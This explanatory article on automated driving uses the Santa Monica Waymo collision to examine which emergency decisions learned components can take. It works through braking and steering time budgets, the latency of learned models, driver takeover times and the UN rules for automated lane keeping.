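# Which emergency decisions in automated vehicles can be delegated to learned systems

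## What an automated vehicle decides, and who can decide it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a person supervising. Companies use such systems to run driverless taxis and delivery vehicles, and some carmakers offer them for motorway traffic in private cars. Most of the driving is routine, such as keeping a lane, maintaining a gap and stopping at red lights. Occasionally there is an emergency, when only an evasive manoeuvre (hard braking, steering or both) can still avoid a collision, and there may be a second or less to perform it. An ADS usually contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers, operating companies and approval authorities therefore have to decide which emergency decisions a learned component may take.

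### A collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo robotaxi, a Jaguar I-Pace, was driving north on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was empty. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly into the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator.

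The ADS chose the response because nobody in the car could have. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the speed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures hold, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at contact that it would have had with the modelled human driving. Both figures are Waymo's own, however, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

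The comparison also starts only when the child comes into view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigators want to know whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. That concerns the ADS's choice to drive at 17 mph on a street where a child might step out. The ADS made that choice before the emergency began, and the car's speed then limited what braking could achieve.

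A Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the impact, calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions for moving to the kerb. Software alone determined the approach speed and the braking, whereas the agent had time to look at the scene when helping with the move to the kerb.

### From sensor to brake

An automated vehicle goes through several steps between detecting a pedestrian and braking. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a description of the surroundings. For example, it identifies a pedestrian and estimates their distance, direction and speed. Prediction software estimates where each road user may be over the next few seconds. A planner then selects a trajectory, which is a series of future positions and the time for each, and a controller converts it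 into commands for the actuators that steer, brake and accelerate.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016), published by the engineering society SAE International in 2021, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. The term excludes choosing a destination and route.

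In a modular system, engineers build these steps as separate components with defined data passing between them. Perception usually uses a neural network, because hand-written rules do a poor job of covering the many ways a child can appear in a camera image. Prediction is often learned too. Some planners search among trajectories using scoring functions and rules that engineers wrote, others use a trained network to propose or rank trajectories, and many combine the two. Control, the last step, mostly uses conventional control equations.

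An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one trained model that turns sensor data into a trajectory. Its developers train it on recorded driving, in simulation, or both. They may also train it to produce intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, to help them inspect it, but engineers may not be able to tell how the trajectory depends on those outputs, if it does at all. A modular planner may contain a line of code that commands braking when a pedestrian's predicted path crosses the car's. A purely end-to-end design has no such line, and the tendency to brake for pedestrians is spread across the model's numerical parameters.

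In a modular system, a hand-written planner only partly keeps emergency decisions away from learned components. A braking rule acts on the output of the perception network, so if the network fails to detect a child, the rule is not triggered. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) contains performance requirements for machine-learned subsystems that the engineering firm and its partners proposed for the UK Department for Transport, including the sensitivity and specificity of object classification. Sensitivity is the share of real pedestrians that the network recognises, and specificity is the share of other things that it correctly does not label as pedestrians. For a given network, a lower threshold for reporting a pedestrian raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the car misses fewer children but brakes hard for more shadows and bin bags. Whoever sets that threshold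 makes part of the braking decision in advance, and the network makes the rest on the road. HORIBA MIRA also recommends testing learned subsystems again inside the complete vehicle, since the combination may behave in ways that the parts did not.

Neither Waymo's post nor the NTSB's preliminary account identifies the component that issued the braking command in Santa Monica. A hand-written rule and a trained planner can produce stops that look the same from the outside.

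### Three kinds of decision

Emergencies differ in how much time they allow and in what a good response requires, so three kinds of decision need separate treatment.

Collision avoidance is the response to a road user or object in the vehicle's path while the system is working properly. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's rules for driver assistance, gives one threshold for imminent collision. The risk is imminent when braking more gently than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, cannot avoid the impact. SAE International classes collision avoidance as part of the normal operation of an automated driving system (ADS), however urgent the response. When a child steps into the road, the ADS therefore may not hand the response to somebody else, because responding is part of the driving task.

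Fallback is the response to a fault or to leaving the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. A failed radar or computing module, or the end of a motorway section, can call for it. It is not always clear when a vehicle has left the domain. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. The system can cross a short worn stretch using its map and the vehicle ahead, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it has to ask a person to take over. A software component has to judge which case applies. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the design domain from the target operating domain, which is the actual routes of a deployment, and the current operating domain, which is the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. These domains may not match, and a vehicle that does not detect the mismatch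 will not begin a fallback.

The remaining kind of decision is how to interpret an unclear scene while the vehicle is stopped or moving slowly. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote person looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. A half-minute delay here is an inconvenience and may cause a traffic jam, but in collision avoidance a decision made that late would be useless. The time available is the main factor that determines who can make which decision.

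A single event can involve all of them. For example, a car may brake for a child, develop a fault while braking, stop across a lane and then need help to move away.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International defines the end state of a fallback, the minimal risk condition, as a stable, stopped state to which a person or an ADS may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes before stopping, or return to the depot. ISO (2024) sorts the manoeuvres that lead to this state into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder, and specifies tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop.

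The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a stricter requirement than its current definition sets. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI described it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is at its minimum. Five months later, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) described it as a stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The term is also ambiguous about whether to allow for the limits of the ADS, so the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) splits it in two. The attainable condition is the best state that the vehicle can reach given those limits. The expected condition is the state that it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for those limits. If a motorway has a clear shoulder but the ADS cannot steer onto it, a vehicle that stops in a live lane reaches the attainable condition but not the expected one.

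The draft UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. According to the United Nations (2026), the text went out to the contracting parties on 30 July 2026 and counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. Proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, whether in lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. A stop can meet this definition and still be a poor decision, because its location matters a good deal to drivers behind. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the draft's reporting rules, states that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe spot.

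### Who must respond at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by the roles of the person and the system. Three of the levels matter here.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout and deal with whatever it misses. UNECE places responsibility for control on the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre. Strictly speaking, an ADS begins at Level 3, where the system performs the complete driving task and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must stay ready to take over when the system issues a transition demand, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At Level 4 the system also carries out the fallback, so nobody needs to take over. Waymo describes the car in Santa Monica as Level 4.

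| | Collision avoidance | Fallback | Unclear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Driver, with assistance | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 | ADS | Person in the seat after a transition demand; in some cases the ADS | Person in the seat after a transition demand, if the ADS cannot proceed |
| Level 4 | ADS | ADS | ADS, with remote advice where the operator provides it |

Responsibility for avoiding collisions passes from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3, earlier than many people assume. A Level 3 car still has someone in the driving seat, but it is designed not to rely on that person to react when a child steps into the road.

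SAE International's levels describe roles and set no performance requirements, so a buyer or regulator can learn from a Level 4 label what the maker intends the system to do, but not how well it does it. The scheme also assigns no level to automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment and then leaves the driving to the driver. It still brakes without the driver's approval, which makes it a familiar example of an emergency decision made by a machine.

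### What delegation means

Five candidates could make each decision: a person in the driving seat, a remote operator, hand-written logic, a learned component, or a learned component under a runtime monitor. A remote operator may give remote assistance (advice or permission, while the system keeps control of steering and braking) or drive remotely, which means controlling the vehicle directly. HORIBA MIRA urges caution about letting remote inputs control a vehicle's motion directly, because an accident or attack can cut or corrupt the signal, and recommends that the vehicle stay safe without it. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the learned component's output while driving and can replace it with a simpler action.

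A decision is delegated to a component when the component's output takes effect without a person's approval. In the case of the empty bag, the vehicle stopped on its own but waited for a human instruction to drive on, so only the decision to stop was delegated.

The definition requires approval beforehand, so the power to override afterwards is not enough. A Level 2 driver can always intervene, but if the system brakes or swerves abruptly, the movement is under way before the driver has judged it. Supervision may then limit the harm from a bad output, but it does not make the output the driver's choice. A company's testing and release of the software is not approval in this sense either, because releasing it is a decision to delegate, made months earlier by people who had never seen the particular street.

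When a learned system chooses the action, a company or a person remains responsible for it. HORIBA MIRA's scheme would require the manufacturer to submit a safety case report for the vehicle, and the operator to submit another for the place where it runs. The manufacturer's report would give a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The law firm Sidley reports that a draft UN global technical regulation requires the ADS as a whole to detect and respond to objects, and to aim to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid, but does not mandate any specific technology. The manufacturer would therefore choose whether to use a rule or a trained network, and would be responsible for that choice. NHTSA's file on the Santa Monica crash lists Waymo LLC as the manufacturer, and the investigators will examine how the company's system should behave near schools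 and what Waymo did after the impact.

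## Calculating how much time an emergency allows

The time budget of an emergency is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which an action can still avoid the collision. The calculation starts with the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the vehicle's closing speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that detects a stationary lorry 100 m ahead has a time to collision of 3.3 s. Subtracting the time the evasive manoeuvre takes gives the time budget. The vehicle's sensors, computers and actuators use some of this budget before the car begins to slow or turn.

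### The last moment to brake

A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. At its original speed it would have covered the same distance in v/(2a) seconds, so braking must begin at least v/(2a) seconds before the predicted impact. In *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues subtract v/(2a) from the time to collision to obtain the "time to brake". If the result is negative, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

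They use a deceleration of 9.81 m/s² for dry asphalt, which is optimistic for many cars. At a more cautious 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s must start braking 64 m from the obstacle, 2.1 s before it would otherwise hit it. The car that detects the lorry at 100 m therefore has 1.2 s before it must start braking.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the Waymo car in Santa Monica needed to brake to stop in time. At an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², stopping from the car's 17 mph (7.6 m/s) takes 4.1 m, and slowing to 6 mph, the company's upper figure for the impact speed, takes 3.6 m. If the car braked at that rate, it needed about half a metre more, which it would have covered in 0.07 s at its original speed. This suggests that a delay of a few hundredths of a second can determine whether a car stops in time.

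### The last moment to steer

Steering avoids a collision by moving the car sideways until it can pass the obstacle. At a constant sideways acceleration a_y, the car moves y = a_y·t²/2 metres sideways in t seconds, so moving y metres takes √(2y/a_y) seconds. Moving 2 m at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 s. In this formula, the time does not depend on forward speed, whereas braking time grows in proportion to it.

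Setting the two times equal gives a crossover speed of 2a·√(2y/a_y), which is 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) with these values. Above that speed, steering is still possible after it is too late to brake, and the reverse is true below it.

| Speed | Last moment to brake (7 m/s²) | Last moment to steer (2 m at 5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.6 s, 5 m before impact | 0.9 s, 7 m |
| 45 km/h | 0.9 s, 11 m | 0.9 s, 11 m |
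| 80 km/h | 1.6 s, 35 m | 0.9 s, 20 m |
| 108 km/h | 2.1 s, 64 m | 0.9 s, 27 m |

The crossover speed depends heavily on how far the car has to move sideways. Ackermann and colleagues calculate 71.6 km/h for a move of 3.6 m, roughly a full lane, with stronger braking and steering than in the table. They also add 0.1 s to the steering time for the car's delay in responding to the wheel, but leave this delay out of their crossover formula. Including it would raise the crossover speed in the table from 45 km/h to 50 km/h.

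Published figures for the last moment to steer differ because some obstacles require the car to move further sideways than others. In a simulation in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), a car could still steer round a crossing pedestrian 0.42 s before impact. According to *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, 0.6 s is too late to avoid a frontal collision by steering, even on a dry road. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a car moves 0.4 m sideways in 0.42 s and 0.9 m in 0.6 s. Either distance may be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path, but not to clear the width of another vehicle.

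*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a simulator experiment by Soudbakhsh, Eskandarian and Moreau that gives a similar figure for a whole manoeuvre. The driver's first steering movement triggered an automatic swerve. On average, drivers began to steer 1.21 s before the predicted impact and the swerve lasted 1.13 s, which left less than a tenth of a second to spare.

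When several manoeuvres are available, the last moment to act is the latest of their deadlines. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines "time to react" this way, taking the maximum over a chosen set of manoeuvres such as braking, steering and accelerating out of the way. At 108 km/h, steering extends the time budget by about 1.2 s, if the car can actually steer.

### What the formulas leave out

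Both formulas assume full braking or full steering from the start, but real actuators need time to build up force. If deceleration rises steadily over 0.3 s, this has roughly the same effect as starting full braking 0.15 s late. Steering can also respond slowly. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* reports a comparison in which steering alone moved the vehicle sideways markedly later than braking individual wheels did.

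A wet road affects braking more than steering. If available grip falls by half, the braking time doubles, but the steering time increases by only 41 per cent because it varies with the inverse square root of acceleration. The car at 30 m/s must then brake at least 4.3 s before impact or steer at least 1.3 s before it, and the crossover speed falls from 45 to 32 km/h. The car can therefore wait longer to steer than to brake over a wider range of speeds, although it is also harder to control in a swerve on a slippery road.

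Braking and steering use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total, a car using 5 m/s² to turn has about 4.9 m/s² left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles and their squares add up. A car that brakes with all its grip cannot swerve. But combining the two can avoid a collision when it is too late for either alone, because slowing gives the car more time to move sideways. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes simultaneous braking and steering as the last action available.

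If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at constant speed, the closing speed replaces v in the braking formula. If that vehicle is braking, the formula gives too late a deadline, which is one reason to keep a safe following distance. An oncoming car that has crossed the centre line is harder to handle, because it will hit even a car that has stopped. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) describes a system for this situation. The system issues a warning when the time to collision falls below about 3.3 s and steers when that time falls below 2 s. If there is no free path, it brakes as hard as possible to reduce the severity of the crash.

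Traffic in the next lane can rule out steering. Ackermann and colleagues simulated a car at 100 km/h approaching a vehicle moving at 25 km/h. When another car was travelling at 120 km/h in the left lane, their system predicted a sufficient gap, waited about 1.2 s beyond the last moment to brake and then swerved. When they raised the other car's speed to 150 km/h, the system predicted that the gap would close and braked immediately, although the lane was still free.

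The system has to decide by the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision, because after that it can only steer away. At motorway speed, steering remains possible for another 1.2 s, but this extra time helps only if the system can predict, before it is too late to stop, that the next lane will stay free.

### The vehicle's own delays

Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. Some of it arises before any software runs. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a roadside warning system that took 30 ms to process an image, while a typical USB camera took 50 to 100 ms to deliver it. Vehicle cameras may be faster, but every camera takes images at intervals. At ten images a second, a child who appears just after one image is taken is invisible to the system for nearly 100 ms.

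More delay follows the decision. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates about 270 ms between a steering command and the resulting movement on a remotely driven test vehicle. The camera and actuation together accounted for nearly 400 ms of the 500 ms total. The researchers estimated the actuation delay by subtracting the other delays from the total, so it is less certain than a direct measurement.

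Passing data between software components can take longer than the computations. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a Level 4 vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Of that, 369 ms went to copying and passing data between programs. Their replacement middleware, which lets programs read sensor data from shared memory, cut the average to 290 ms. At 64 km/h, that shortens an emergency stop by 4.1 m without any change to the network or the brakes.

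These are averages, and the system may run slower than average during an emergency. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that timing requirements have to be met across the whole path from sensor to actuator, and that adding a margin to the longest measured delay can still underestimate the worst case.

Subtracting roughly 100 ms for the camera and 270 ms for actuation from the time budget gives the time left for computation. For the car approaching the lorry, 0.8 s of the 1.2 s is left. If a pedestrian in town steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the time to collision is 1.4 s and the braking time is 0.6 s, so the time budget is just over 0.8 s. Subtracting the same allowance leaves a little under half a second for perception, planning and messages.

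### How quickly learned models respond

An end-to-end model can respond well within half a second. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a project of BMW and the Technical University of Munich, reports a measured time of 35 ms per plan on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer small enough to install in a vehicle. Vision-language-action models, which combine image processing with a language model, can take longer because they often write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory.

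The reasoning takes time because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Alpamayo 1.5 needed 717 ms per trajectory on a workstation graphics card. It spent 87 ms encoding the images, 165 ms processing them together with the prompt, 272 ms writing the reasoning and 193 ms calculating the trajectory. On a Jetson Thor, another Nvidia computer for use in vehicles and robots, the total rose to 3.8 s.

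Li and colleagues shortened each step by reusing work on earlier images, drafting several tokens at once, skipping some repeated trajectory calculations and using lower-precision numbers. The total time fell to 151 ms on the workstation card and 944 ms on the Thor. When the accelerated model generated six alternative trajectories instead of one, it still took 1.5 s on the Thor.

Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a latency of only 99 ms, including 70 ms of reasoning, for an earlier model in the same family on a comparable workstation card. Li and colleagues measured 704 ms for the released version of that model. Differences in size and input may explain much of the gap. Nvidia's experiments used two front cameras and included models much smaller than the released Alpamayo 1.5, which has ten billion parameters and usually processes sixteen images from four cameras. *Latency Analysis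 and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4 s on another Nvidia machine, a DGX Spark. Latency therefore needs to be measured with the exact model, inputs and computer that the vehicle will use.

Other models are even slower. The multi-step reasoning model in *FactorDrive* (2026) averaged 3.5 s per plan on an H100, a data-centre processor. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) uses shortcuts to speed up two world-action models, which predict how the scene will develop as well as how the car should move. On a vehicle-mounted Orin processor, the shortcuts cut one model's time from 1.7 s to 0.87 s and the other's from 5.1 s to 3.7 s.

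General-purpose models are currently too slow for any emergency. In *DrivingBench* (2026), such models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they computed. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 s for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 s for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically moved about 4 m between the latest camera image the model had received and its command.

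| Model | Computer | Latency | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, language model off | Jetson AGX Orin | 35 ms | 0.5 m | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| DRIFT, language model on | Jetson AGX Orin | 172 ms | 2.4 m | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| SimLingo, a larger language-based model | Jetson AGX Orin | 418 ms | 5.8 m | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | Workstation card | 151 ms | 2.1 m | Li and colleagues |
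| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 13 m | Li and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52 m | Li and colleagues |
| FactorDrive | H100 | 3,460 ms | 48 m | *FactorDrive* |

The response to a sudden event can take up to twice the latency in the table if a model begins a new plan only after finishing the last one. A pedestrian who appears just after the model has received its images is missing from the current plan and included only in the next. For the pedestrian at 12 m, a little under half a second is available for computation. DRIFT meets this limit with its language model on or off, as long as messaging is fast. SimLingo would sometimes be too late. The accelerated Alpamayo meets the limit on the workstation card but not on the Thor.

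The length of the reasoning adds further uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues never saw Alpamayo write more than 20 tokens, but its default limit is 256. At their measured rate of 10 tokens a second, reaching that limit would take about 25 s. Some models adjust the length of their reasoning to the scene. One of these, AutoVLA, takes 1.1 s in its fast mode and 10.5 s in its slow mode, according to *AutoMoT* (2026). An unusual scene may require the slow mode when there is least time for it. A strict limit on output length would bound the delay but could make the reasoning worse.

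Designers can instead let the car act without waiting for the text. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the part of the model that produces actions does not use the reasoning generated in the same cycle, which cut latency by a factor of up to 3.4 without reducing performance in the paper's tests. *RT-VLA* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one and generates an explanation afterwards, on request. Such an explanation may help an investigator, but it does not affect the car's response.

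Another design runs a slow model and a fast one side by side. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a large model updates its interpretation of the scene, and a much smaller one uses that interpretation to choose an action twenty times a second. *AutoMoT* reports that a similar arrangement takes 37 ms per action, compared with 117 ms when reasoning and action run together, but it does not specify the processor. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) suggests pairing a planner that takes 1.1 s on a data-centre processor with a faster controller.

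When a child steps out in front of a vehicle that combines a large, slow model with a small, fast one, the large model's latest interpretation of the scene may date from before she appeared. The small model then has to respond without an interpretation that includes her, so the large model's skill at reasoning about traffic is weak evidence of how the car will respond. In DRIFT, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found almost the same simulated driving score with the language model off (96.07) as with it running at every step (96.03), which suggests that a car need not drive worse when it relies on the fast model alone.

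Speeding up a model does not by itself make it fit for emergencies. In 100 simulated driving clips, Li and colleagues recorded a collision rate of 0.15 for the accelerated Alpamayo and 0.19 for the original. Both rates are far too high to rely on either version without something else to catch its errors.

### Slowing down before danger appears

A vehicle can give itself more time to respond by slowing down before it detects any danger. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. At 50 km/h, the time to collision is 0.9 s and the braking time is 1.0 s, so even immediate braking cannot prevent the collision. At 30 km/h, the vehicle has just over 0.8 s to spare before it must brake, because it takes longer to reach the pedestrian and needs less distance to stop.

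A car with a total delay of t seconds and a braking deceleration of a can stop within d metres if its speed v satisfies v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d. If something could emerge from a hidden area 5 m ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s allows about 20 km/h and a delay of 0.2 s about 25 km/h. A slower computer can therefore be acceptable if the vehicle drives more slowly near hidden areas. The calculation does not cover a child who emerges closer than 5 m or runs into the side of the car.

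*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tests this idea in a simulation of a road crest with a stationary vehicle hidden behind it. A planner that considered only visible obstacles could not stop in time when the vehicle came into view. The paper's planner plans for a clear road but always keeps a braking plan in case it is not clear, allowing one planning cycle of 0.2 s before the brakes act. It slowed before the crest and was able to stop.

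*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar method to an intersection with a blocked view. The planner calculates a faster trajectory and a cautious fallback that share the same first section, so the car can put off choosing between them until it has a better view. In simulation, a planner that ignored the hidden areas collided. The paper's planner took only 24 ms on average to calculate its trajectories.

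Choosing the approach speed is a safety decision that allows much more time than any braking that follows. A model that takes 3 s to interpret a scene is too slow to respond to a child stepping out, but it could recognise a school at drop-off time from a distance and slow the car. If it misses the school, the car will arrive too fast for any later component to stop it in time. The car would also obstruct traffic if the model slowed it for a possible child behind every parked car.

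The table groups emergencies by time budget, without subtracting the vehicle's own delays. A different speed or a better view can move the same hazard from one row to another.

| Time budget | Examples | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | A pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead at 30 km/h (0.8 s); an oncoming car crosses the centre line at close range | Fast onboard software; a reasoning model only if its complete response takes a few tenths of a second |
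| 1–10 s | A stationary lorry comes into view 100–200 m ahead at 108 km/h (1.2–4.5 s for braking); lane lines disappear; a sensor fails while others still work | Onboard software; slower reasoning models towards the upper end; sometimes a person in the driving seat, depending on takeover time |
| Over 10 s | An empty bag lies in front of a stopped vehicle; a motorway section ends some distance ahead; a car needs to move to the kerb after a minor collision | Slow models or a person, including a remote one if the network connection works |

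## Handing control to a person in the driving seat

A person in the driving seat, whether supervising at Level 2 or on call at Level 3, can make an emergency decision only if they respond within the time budget. For the car travelling at 108 km/h that detects the lorry 100 m ahead, that budget is 1.2 s for braking and about 2.4 s for steering.

### From the alert to stable control

In a takeover, the driver notices an alert or a hazard, looks at the road, works out what is happening and chooses a response. They then move their hands and feet to the controls and begin to steer or brake. The takeover is complete only when they have brought the car back to a steady course at a safe speed.

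Most experiments stop timing before that last stage. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define takeover time as the interval between the request, or the critical event if there is no request, and the driver's first intervention. Several of the studies they cover count an intervention once the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal to 10 per cent. A driver can do either before understanding the scene. In some experiments they cite, drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver had too little time to respond safely.

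In another experiment by members of the same group, participants took longer to move their arms from a non-driving task to the controls than to notice and process the request to take over.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 s on average. In another, the car gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took over after 19.8 s on average.

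Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in which drivers with a time budget of 3 s took over after 1.14 s on average, and drivers with 7 s took 3.04 s. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. The overall mean of 2.72 s is therefore a poor estimate of takeover time in an emergency, because it includes takeovers that were not urgent.

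The meta-analysis includes a statistical model that separates the effect of urgency from other influences. Its baseline is a driver at Level 3 or above who is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free, hears a request to take over, has no more than 8 s before a collision and does not need to consider other traffic. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
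|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No audible request | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency, such as 8–15 s available | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency, such as 15 s or more available | 3.43 s |

The baseline driver is too late to brake for the lorry, because after 2.15 s the car is 35 m away and needs 64 m to stop. The driver can still steer around it for another 0.3 s, if they decide at once to swerve and the next lane is free. The effects in the model multiply, so a driver who is holding a phone and has other traffic to consider takes about 3.25 s. By then the car has covered 97 m of the 100 m to the lorry.

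These estimates probably overstate how quickly drivers respond in some respects. Participants responded about 1 s faster the second time they had to take over within the same experiment, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. A car owner may get their first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. On the other hand, only five studies used a real car, and people may respond less urgently in a simulator because they know nothing can hurt them.

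An average also hides the slow responses that cause collisions. Response times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), but the data do not show how slow the slowest one in a thousand would be. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. They discuss earlier reviews that did suggest figures. According to one, less than 7 s is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 s is adequate.

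There is less agreement about how well people drive after taking over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, Liang (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found that longer time budgets lengthen takeovers and improve performance. However, Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time. They took the claim about performance from an older review of eleven studies, a much smaller body of evidence.

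### The rules for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text (United Nations, *UN Regulation No 157*, 2021) limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amended text (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023) allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes to reach a safer stopping place.

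The regulation assigns decisions that can wait to the driver. The system keeps driving while the driver responds to a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't take over. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, it issues the demand when it detects the problem. Within 4 s of issuing a demand, the system must escalate the warning and, unless the car is stationary, add a haptic signal such as vibration.

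If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a stop. It must wait at least 10 s after the demand starts before beginning this "minimum risk manoeuvre", but after a severe failure it may begin at once. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and must switch on the hazard lights. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 s and another 163 m while braking at that rate, so the whole procedure can take more than half a kilometre.

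A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but sensors may not detect an obstacle in time. The 2021 text required a forward detection range of at least 46 m, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 2.8 s. If the system issued a transition demand when it detected a stationary obstacle at that range, the baseline driver would have about 10 m left to stop. The car needs about twice that distance, even when braking at 7 m/s².

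The system must therefore perform the emergency manoeuvre itself. The United Nations treats a collision risk as imminent here when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, the same threshold as in its rules for driver assistance. With a stationary obstacle, that point comes 3.0 s before impact at 108 km/h and 1.7 s before impact at 60 km/h, ignoring brake delay. The risk from the lorry first seen at 100 m becomes imminent a third of a second later, well before a typical driver would have touched a pedal.

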